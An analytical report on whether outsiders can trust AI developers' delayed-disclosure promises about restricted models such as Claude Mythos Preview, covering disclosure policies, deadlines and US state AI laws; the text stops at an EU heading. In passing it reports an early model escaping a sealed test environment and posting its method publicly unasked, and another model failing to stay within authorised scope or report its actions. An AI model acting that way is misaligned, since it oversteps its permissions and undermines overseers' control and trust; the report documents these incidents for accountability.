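# Whether outside observers can rely on delayed disclosure about restricted AI models

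## What restricted models are and why details are published late

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer keeps for internal use or gives only to selected organisations. A developer practises delayed disclosure when it publishes some information about such a model at once and holds back the rest until a stated date or event. Most of the people who have to judge the developer's promise to publish the rest are outside observers: journalists, researchers, customers, legislators and citizens who have only public information.

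Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, is the main recent example of a restricted model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the programme for selected users, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity.

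Anthropic limited the model's release because the model was skilled at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit writing as a primary motive for the limited release. No rule required Anthropic to restrict the model. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Such restrictions had been rare for large language models. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* traces the last major case to 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 model for fear of misinformation.

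### Internal use, partner access and blocked functions

Some models are restricted more tightly than others. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Some models are only ever used internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), adds that the company intends to keep this "Model 2" for internal use only. Unless someone leaks it, the public learns of such a model only when the developer chooses to mention it.

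Partner access lets people outside the developer use the model, and a developer can expand that access. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and by August it was offering Mythos 5 through a security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Partners can see how the model behaves, but they may not be free to tell others. Confidentiality agreements bound the first Glasswing partners, who had asked for them, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman's statement relayed by Tech Brew. Anthropic later loosened the agreements.

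A developer can also sell a model to everyone but block some of its functions with classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic covered a public model, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted Mythos 5 in a single system card, where it judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. In October 2026 it opened three tiers of access that give security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. A researcher who tests only the public version of such a model therefore learns little about the blocked functions.

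### Four things an outsider may want to know

Developers usually describe what a restricted model can do by publishing test results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the model attacked the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview produced 181. Understanding AI points out that the test covered one layer of Firefox's defences, so these exploits would not have taken over a user's machine, and that most of them relied on two flaws Mozilla has since patched. Outsiders can discount the result for these limits, but they cannot rerun the test without access to the model.

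In April, Anthropic claimed that its model had found thousands of serious software flaws, but it described only a few. For some of the others, it published hash commitments, which are short fingerprints of secret documents that anyone can use to check the documents once they are published. The maintainers of the affected software also have some of this information, because they receive reports about flaws in their own software.

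Researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sealed test environment and send a message to a colleague. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In a later group of incidents, Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The developer normally holds the records of such events, and anyone affected may not know that a model was involved.

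The safeguards around a restricted model include classifiers, monitoring of the model's actions, and protection of the files that contain the trained model. A full description would help an attacker get around these safeguards, so public assurances that they are strong tend to omit the details a reader would need to check the claim.

### System cards and risk reports

Most of this information appears in two kinds of document. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers, among other things, possible help with chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, signs of misbehaviour and performance on standard tests. It was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally. Anthropic corrected the card the next day, removing, among other errors,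 a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview.

A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much danger a developer's models pose. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview first estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful on its own initiative, such as planting a hidden weakness in code or corrupting safety research. It then estimates how likely the attempt would be to succeed against Anthropic's monitoring and security. From these two estimates, it concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

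Anthropic has committed to producing a risk report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports must cover all public models, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The company therefore decides whether the reports must cover its least visible models.

The evidence and conclusions in a risk report may depend on passages that the public cannot read. Anthropic says it redacts, or removes from the public version, text that would make misuse easier or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted a whole appendix. The table of contents does not indicate the appendix's subject, but readers can at least see that something is missing there.

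### Why developers wait, and when each reason lapses

The simplest reason for delay is unpatched software. Anyone who publishes the details of a flaw before a fix exists gives them to attackers as well as defenders. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Security researchers' standard practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish once a fix is released or a deadline passes.

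A patch removes this reason for delay only once users have installed it. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch comes out before it publishes full technical details. Patching can also be slow. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. For the rest, the original reason for delay still held unless a deadline had overridden it.

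Some information would help attackers even after every known flaw was patched. Someone who reads how a model combined several small weaknesses into one attack can try the same method on other software. A description of how somebody got past a classifier can help attackers in the same way. Information that helps someone develop a biological weapon may stay dangerous indefinitely.

Secrecy about a capability loses value once others have it too. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If that is right, hiding how good Mythos Preview is at finding flaws will protect very little by the middle of 2027. Even from the start, it may have protected less than it seemed to. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie report that the company Aisle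 reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. However, Aisle worked from examples already in print, and finding a flaw is harder when nobody has told you it exists.

Trade secrets lapse when competitors catch up or when the technique goes out of use. No one can set a date for either event in advance. The developer is usually the best judge of whether one has happened, but it also benefits from claiming that neither has.

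A developer may also restrict a model for reasons it does not want to publicize. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests two for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve it widely. A leaked draft of the announcement described the model as very expensive to run, and partners paid five times the price of Opus 4.6. Or Anthropic may have wanted to keep rivals from studying the model, as competitors had done with OpenAI's o1, whose main ideas they copied within months. Both are guesses based on incentives, and the newsletter could not confirm that its copy of the draft was authentic. Google and Microsoft were also partners from the first day, which makes it less likely that the restriction was mainly meant to keep the model from competitors. Still, Anthropic would have made the same announcement whether it lacked computing power or wanted to protect users from hackers,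 so an outsider could not tell these motives apart by reading it.

Embarrassment is another reason developers publish details late. It doesn't always stop them from disclosing faults, as Anthropic's admissions about its own processes show. When it does cause a delay, the delay lasts until the developer has fixed the fault or somebody else is about to reveal it. Because nobody has stated this reason, no outside event shows observers when it has ended.

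A fixed publication date is therefore more believable for some kinds of information than for others. With a single software flaw, the maintainer knows whether a patch exists, and the public often does too. Once users have installed the patch, there is little legitimate reason for silence, so the promised date can fall close to the end of the danger. Attack methods and details of safeguards may stay dangerous for years beyond a promised date. A developer that names a date for those has either concluded that the danger will be over by then or intends to publish a version with the dangerous parts removed, and outsiders should expect the trimmed version. After an incident, once the developer has investigated and closed the gap, security rarely requires further delay, so a date is easy to set, but this is also when the developer is most tempted to let it slip.

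### Why outsiders depend on the developer

The developer holds most of the information and selects what the public sees first. Schneier and Lie called the April announcement a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed cases, but not how often the model raised a false alarm in its unfiltered output. Without that rate, nobody could tell whether the showcased successes were typical.

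By November, outside security firms under contract to Anthropic had examined 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed that 94.2% of those they examined were real flaws. This makes it hard to dismiss the April claims entirely. But Anthropic's practice was to send the firms the most severe findings first, so the share of false alarms among all the candidates is still unknown.

The developer also chooses the date. Anthropic set its own deadline for Project Glasswing, which was to report publicly within 90 days. It also decides when to make exceptions. Its disclosure policy lets it extend a deadline when a fix is unusually complex, and it decides what to redact by weighing public benefit against commercial harm. Outside reviewers see some of the redacted text, but ordinarily no outsider decides whether an exception was justified.

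Public officials do not get much more information than other outsiders. After Anthropic disclosed the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company with questions. In a follow-up letter, he listed the questions it had not fully answered, including whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

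Sometimes the developer does not learn of an incident until months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of the company's records that found, in August, an incident from January. A promise to disclose incidents covers only those the developer has noticed, and searching at this scale is expensive.

### Three meanings of "rely"

To say that one relies on a promise of later disclosure can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

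Relying on delayed disclosure can mean being confident that the developer will publish something. This sense is the easiest to check, since anyone can look for the document, and the easiest for a developer to satisfy, since a short blog post counts.

Relying on delayed disclosure can mean trusting that a document will appear on time. To check this, an observer needs to know which event the deadline is counted from, and that event may be private, such as a report to a software maintainer or the first day of a partner's access. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges that partners were using Mythos Preview well before 7 April, while the analysis that Anthropic's policy required on release came out only that day. Anthropic's own announcement confirms the early access, mentioning partners who had used the model for several weeks. Whether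 this was a breach depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it.

Finally, it can mean confidence that the published account will be true and complete. A report can contain no false sentence and still mislead through what it leaves out. For its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review part of the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then published the resulting criticisms, including that it had redacted in full an incident the model rated among the most informative. Readers know about that gap because Anthropic chose to print the criticism, and the report would have looked more complete without it.

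## Reading what a disclosure promise commits the developer to

An observer can hold a developer only to the words it published. Those words are often spread over an announcement, a technical post, a standing policy and a page of definitions, and they do not always agree. Before asking whether a developer kept its promise, it helps to copy out each relevant sentence with its date and check it against eight questions:

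1. What will the developer publish? A full technical document, a short summary and a page of totals can all pass for a "report".
2. What event starts the clock, and can the public see it happen?
3. On what date does the time run out?
4. Which exceptions allow the developer to publish later, or not at all?
5. Who decides whether an exception applies?
6. What may the developer leave out?
7. If the developer misses the date, does it have to say so?
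8. Can the developer rewrite the terms, and would new terms apply to deadlines that are already running?

The verb in a disclosure promise matters as much as the date. If a developer writes that it "will publish" by 1 June and publishes nothing, any observer can show that it broke its word. If it writes that it "aims to publish" by 1 June, it has only described an intention, so an observer would need evidence that the developer never tried, and that evidence is inside the company. Phrases such as "would generally" and "as appropriate" weaken a promise in much the same way.

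### The 90-day report on Project Glasswing

In its announcement of 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "within 90 days, Anthropic will report publicly on what we've learned". The report was also to cover "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". The passage uses the word "will" and includes no provision for an extension. Anthropic did not specify when the 90 days start, but the natural reading is that they start on the date of the announcement, which puts the deadline at 6 July 2026.

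The promise specifies the report's contents much less tightly than its date. "What we've learned" sets no minimum length and no list of topics. The phrase "that can be disclosed" excludes some material without specifying who decides, so in practice the choice falls to Anthropic and the companies whose software is at issue. A two-page post of totals would satisfy this wording. The "initial update" that Anthropic published on 22 May, halfway to the deadline, might also satisfy it, because the April wording does not settle whether an early post under another name counts as the promised report.

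The promises around the 90-day sentence are softer. Anthropic said it would "share as much as we can", and that partners would share information with each other as far as they were able. It also said it would work with security organisations on practical recommendations, "potentially" covering seven topics that range from software updates to standards for regulated industries. The 90-day deadline does not cover these recommendations, which have no date.

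The promise also binds only Anthropic, and its partners found most of the flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 between April and October, about 4% of the total. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened the partners' confidentiality terms in May, letting them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Each partner can choose whether to share, so an observer who wants to know what a particular company found has to look for a promise from that company.

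### A clock that may never start

On the day of the announcement, Carlini and colleagues made a more exact promise about the flaws for which they had published only hashes. Once the disclosure process for a flaw was complete, Anthropic would "replace each commit hash with a link to the underlying document". It would do so "no later than 90 plus 45 days" (135 days) after reporting the flaw to the affected party. They also wrote that "we commit to releasing at least these", referring to the flaws mentioned in the post.

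This promise leaves less room for argument than the Glasswing one because each hash already identifies the document that Anthropic has to publish. However, when Anthropic made the same promise in its main announcement, it said it would reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place" and gave no number of days. If a maintainer never fixes a flaw, Anthropic has to publish after 135 days under the technical post, but never has to under the announcement. The technical post is the better text to hold the company to because it is more specific.

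Suppose a developer finds three flaws on 1 March 2030, publishes a hash of the document describing each one, and promises to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. The weak point of this promise is that the 135 days start only when the developer reports the flaw, and the developer chooses when to do that.

| Flaw | Developer reports it to the maintainer | Last day to publish |
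|---|---|---|
| A | 10 March 2030 | 23 July 2030 |
| B | 1 September 2030 | 14 January 2031 |
| C | Not yet | None |

As of 1 December 2030, the developer has published the document for A and nothing for B or C, and it has broken no promise. If it reports C on 1 June 2031, the document for C is due on 14 October 2031, more than nineteen months after the discovery. If it never reports C, it never has to publish a document for C.

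Many flaws known to Anthropic are in C's position. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and maintainers had received reports on 1,862 findings through that route. Some of the remainder were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic states that many confirmed flaws were still unreported because it lacked the capacity to report them. In May, it had counted 827 confirmed but unreported flaws of high or critical severity. There can be good reasons to report more slowly, and some maintainers had asked the company to do so because they needed more time to write patches, but a delay in reporting postpones publication equally whatever the reason.

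Anthropic has not always described what starts the 90-day period in the same way. Its May update described the industry's convention as publishing flaws 90 days after they are discovered, and said Anthropic's own policy did the same. Counted from discovery, even flaw C would have been due on 30 May 2030. A 90-day deadline is therefore clear only when the event that starts the count is also given.

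Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of hashes, helps outsiders estimate when a report was sent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry shows only the hash and the date of commitment until the maintainer has been told. After that, it also shows a status, severity ratings and the date of discovery. It doesn't show the date of the report, but an observer who saves a copy of the ledger at each update can narrow it down. If an entry was marked "pre-disclosure" on 2 October and "disclosed" on 2 November, Anthropic sent the report between those dates, and a 90-day period would end between 31 December and 31 January.

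The word "disclosed" can mislead, because in both the ledger and the dashboard's headline count of vulnerabilities it means that Anthropic has told the maintainer. The public learns the name of the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes.

### Anthropic's disclosure policy before and after its revision

The promise about hashes refers to Anthropic's standing policy on software flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, has since shortened most of the policy's periods for flaws that the company reports on or after 1 January 2027.

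| Term | Flaws reported before 1 January 2027 | Flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
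| Extension for a maintainer who is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |

Anthropic's reason for shortening the period was that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so flaws no longer stay private for months. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 31 December 2026, the 90-day period ends on 31 March 2027, but if it reports the flaw a day later, the period ends on 31 January.

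Anthropic's revised policy gives precise time periods but uses imprecise verbs to describe what the company will do. Anthropic writes that "we aim to share details publicly with defenders" after the stated period, and that it "would generally wait" 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* quotes the same verbs from the older version.

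Garrity, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, argued that the older policy contradicted itself. In one place, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner. In another, it would generally wait 45 days after the patch to publish full technical details. The revised policy keeps both sentences, with new numbers. They can be consistent if Anthropic publishes the basic facts when the patch comes out and the full technical details after the wait. But the policy does not define the difference between "details" and "full technical details", so an observer cannot tell exactly what Anthropic should publish on the day of the patch.

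The exceptions in the revised policy cover a wide range of cases:

- Anthropic may depart from the whole timeline if it determines that there is a compelling security-related reason.
- It may grant a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, on request. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the extension is 7 days.
- When a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the support needed to respond before the public learns of it. The policy sets no limit on how long this can take.
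- It may lengthen the wait after a patch if the patch is unusually complex to deploy or the affected software is unusually widespread.
- In "extenuating circumstances", including findings that are exceptionally complex to fix, it may adjust any deadline.

Anthropic decides whether each of these exceptions applies, and a maintainer can ask for more time but cannot insist on it. The exception for widely used software makes delay easiest to justify for the flaws that affect the most people, which are also the ones outsiders most want to know about.

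Maintainers have also gained some influence over the deadline through severity ratings. When they disagree with Anthropic about how severe a flaw is, the company generally accepts their rating, unless, for example, it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. The rating didn't affect the deadline under the old terms, which gave every ordinary flaw 90 days. From January, a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days.

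Extensions can also conflict with the promise about hashes. If a maintainer gets the 14-day extension under the old policy and releases a patch on day 104, the full details appear 45 days later, on day 149. That is two weeks past the limit that Carlini and colleagues set in April, and they listed no exceptions to it. An observer who reports that such a document is late should state which text they are relying on.

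Anthropic excluded from the revision any findings that no person has reviewed, such as the output of OSS Scanner, its free service for checking open-source code. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the company did not say which deadline those findings follow. This omission may affect many findings. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the usual check by an outside firm. Some of those maintainers had asked for untriaged findings.

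For flaws that are inherently slow to fix, Anthropic will instead agree on a timeline with the vendor. Its examples are flaws in critical infrastructure software and flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The November post sets no maximum length for these timelines and does not commit the company to publishing them.

### Omissions, missed dates and new terms

When a disclosure window closes, Anthropic adds a page for the flaw to its dashboard, with the project's name, the type of bug and the severity. According to Anthropic, the page includes an analysis only if the underlying report has substantive content. The company never removes a hash from the ledger, and if it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry with the date and, where recorded, the reason. But it can reverse a publication by taking down the text of the report and the document behind the hash, leaving the hash and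 the identifiers. Anyone who intends to check a document later should therefore download it as soon as it appears.

These rules make it hard for Anthropic to delete an entry unnoticed, but they do much less to expose a late one. The dashboard's glossary defines "withdrawn" and "duplicate" entries but has no term for an entry that is past its deadline. If Anthropic adjusts a deadline in extenuating circumstances, the policy commits it to communicate the change and the reason "as appropriate". The policy does not say who must be told, so a private email to the maintainer would be enough.

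In November, Anthropic did volunteer that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported were past the 90-day deadline and still not public. It did not say how many. It was giving the maintainers another 30 days before publishing the reports.

Even this new deadline is unclear. Thirty days from the post is 16 December 2026, but each maintainer's period starts with a private notice. The sentence also ends by referring to the updated policy "starting January 1, 2027", so it could mean publication from mid-December or from January. An observer who wants to avoid a dispute should wait until the later date before calling the reports overdue a second time.

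Anthropic handled the November revision of its disclosure terms fairly. It announced the change more than six weeks before it took effect and left existing deadlines alone. However, the policy does not oblige the company to do the same next time. The closest thing to such an obligation is in the April post, where Carlini and colleagues said the company might have to relax its human review of findings and committed to announcing any such change in advance. That commitment covers the review process and does not clearly extend to deadlines.

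Anthropic's policy page now gives the new periods and repeats only the 90-day deadline from the old timelines. An observer who did not save the earlier version has to rely on people who quoted it, such as Garrity. It is worth saving a dated copy of the exact text of any promise of later disclosure on the day it is published.

### "Much more detail", with no date

In its 22 May update, Anthropic said it could not yet describe its partners' findings in full without putting users at risk, so it gave examples and totals instead. It promised to "provide much more detail about what we've learned" once patches for the flaws Mythos Preview had found were "widely deployed".

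The promise uses the word "will", but no observer could ever show that it is overdue, because it has no date and its trigger is undefined. The condition might refer to all the flaws the model had discovered by May, to most of them, or to those it discovered afterwards. If it means every flaw, a single abandoned project could delay the report forever. Anthropic also did not say what share of users must install a patch before it counts as widely deployed. The dashboard does not help, since it counts the patches that maintainers have released and carries a warning that users may not have installed them.

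The same update contains a vague promise that is much easier to check. Mythos Preview had found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The maintainers had already patched the flaw, and Anthropic promised to release its full technical analysis "in the coming weeks". The promise covers one document about one identified flaw and doesn't depend on any outside event. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether eight weeks is too long, but a delay of eight months would clearly break the promise.

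Anthropic could easily have made the broader promise checkable. It could have set a threshold for the share of flaws patched, or promised to publish an account by a certain date with the unpatched flaws left out. When it announced the programme's expansion on 2 June, it described plans to expand access further and to share advice on reporting flaws, but it set no new date for a public report.

### What other restricted releases came with

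A restricted launch does not in itself commit a developer to publish anything later. Developers that restrict a model often promise wider access later but make no promise about information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, describes such a launch in June, in which about 20 partners approved by the US government received the model first, with broad access to follow. Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

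OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) announced a model that went to a limited set of organisations before paying customers could use it. The company planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security work. In November, it released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that had passed its verification programmes, and to business customers through its security product. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

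| Model and launch date | First users | Information given at launch | Promised for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing partners | System card, risk assessment, test results, details of some patched flaws, hashes for others | Public report within 90 days; documents behind the hashes within 135 days of each report to a maintainer |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | A limited set of organisations | Test results | Wider access and less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through Daybreak |
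| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Totals of flaws found in Firefox and exploits written for Linux; a "Critical" cybersecurity rating | Access for all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Verified organisations and some business customers | Prices, technical limits and a comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 on an internal test | TecAdmin's entry lists no promise of later disclosure |

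The only commitment CNA reports for GPT-6 Cyber concerns access. OpenAI may have made others, because a news item can easily omit a sentence from a long system card. Before claiming that a developer made no promise, an observer should search the launch announcement, the system card and the standing policies for the words "will", "later" and "days".

A developer can also give a reason for withholding a model without setting a date for saying more. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeated that explanation when the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but added no test results for the scrapped model.

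OpenAI promised no date for disclosing software flaws. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company said it would leave its timelines "open-ended by default", but reserved the right to publish when it determined, for example, that this was in the public interest. At the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI said it had reported 304 critical findings in Linux to the maintainers. If the 2025 policy still applies, OpenAI could leave those findings unpublished indefinitely without breaking a promise.

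OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more flaws, but they reached opposite conclusions about deadlines. OpenAI also expected the flaws to be more complex, and wanted to give maintainers more time to fix them. Anthropic expected other people's models to find the same flaws, and cut the time to 30 days for the serious ones. Either policy may be better for security, but only Anthropic's sets a date that outsiders can check.

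## Finding out whether any law enforces the promise

A developer that breaks a published promise has not necessarily broken a law. The promise has legal force if a statute requires the same document, or if a statute obliges the developer to follow a policy that contains the promise. It may also have force if breaking it wrongs somebody who can sue under general law. For each law that might apply, an observer needs to know:

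- whether it covers a model that only staff or selected partners use;
- what the developer must publish, and what it files in confidence;
- when each document is due;
- how large the penalty is, and who can bring a case.

Three American state laws and the European Union's AI Act come closest to addressing delayed disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but some of its duties, including an annual audit, start a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

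### Whether partner access counts as deployment

The state laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The main duty to publish begins when a developer "deploys" a model. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, deploying means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require the model to be on sale to the public. A company that uses a restricted model to look for flaws in its own products is a third party using it, so a programme like Project Glasswing appears to count as deployment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

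Access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception clearly covers a safety institute that tests a model before launch. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) extends this exception to research. A developer might therefore describe a partner programme as an evaluation, but the "primary purpose" requirement makes that description hard to defend once partners are using the model for real work.

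The exception matters for the weeks before 7 April 2026, when partners already had Mythos Preview but Anthropic had not yet published its system card. If the partners were mainly evaluating the model, the report was not yet due under California's law. If they were mainly using it to secure their own software, and the model was above the computing threshold, the report was due when they started. An outsider would need to see the partners' instructions or contracts to know which they were mainly doing.

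None of the three states requires a public report on a model that the developer uses only internally, because such a model is not deployed. This would apply to Anthropic's Model 2 for as long as the company keeps it internal.

### What the states require in public and in private

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report must include basic information such as a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

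A summary of the risk assessment is due on the day a developer first gives a covered model to partners, so the developer cannot lawfully delay all disclosure of the assessment. An observer who is told to wait for it should ask for the transparency report immediately.

The statutes do little to enforce promises about anything else. They do not require a list of the software flaws a model found, an account of what partners learned, or any further public report 90 days after launch. "Catastrophic risk" is also a narrow term. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A model could find thousands of ordinary software flaws, and these laws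 would not require the developer to tell the public about them.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials must restrict access to these summaries, and California and Illinois exempt them from public records requests. New York evidently meant to do the same, but its exemption refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could point to the mismatch, though the state would have other grounds for refusing, such as trade secrets.

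| Term | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where internal-risk summaries go | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency agrees to |
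| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First annual report on incidents, with names removed | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

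New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement". The items the act lists for this statement are the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, so observers should not expect it to describe a model.

The incident rules cover less than their name suggests. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model are critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into an outside company's systems during a misconfigured test might meet none of these conditions. A developer's promise to disclose "incidents" may therefore be much wider than its legal duty, and an observer cannot assume that a state official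 has received a report.

### How a voluntary promise can become binding

Each state law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalties in the table apply both to breaking the framework and to failing to publish a required document. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce. If a developer's framework commits it to publishing a risk report every six months, missing a deadline violates the law.

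The same sentence in a blog post has no such effect, so the observer has to find out which document the developer designated as its framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. California law binds the company to the scaling policy's schedule of risk reports only as far as the compliance framework adopts it.

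A developer can also change its framework without an official's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The rule at least creates a public record of the change, which is more than Anthropic's policy on software flaws guarantees.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and they forbid large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. This exemption covers a developer that promised to publish by June, meant to do so, and ran out of time. A developer that missed a date in its framework and later claimed full compliance has probably broken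 the law.

A developer that redacts a document the law requires must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which has a redacted appendix and doesn't explain the redaction, shows why this rule is useful. But the rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute, so it may not cover a voluntary report.

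Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent compliance audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first report could appear in 2029.

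### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

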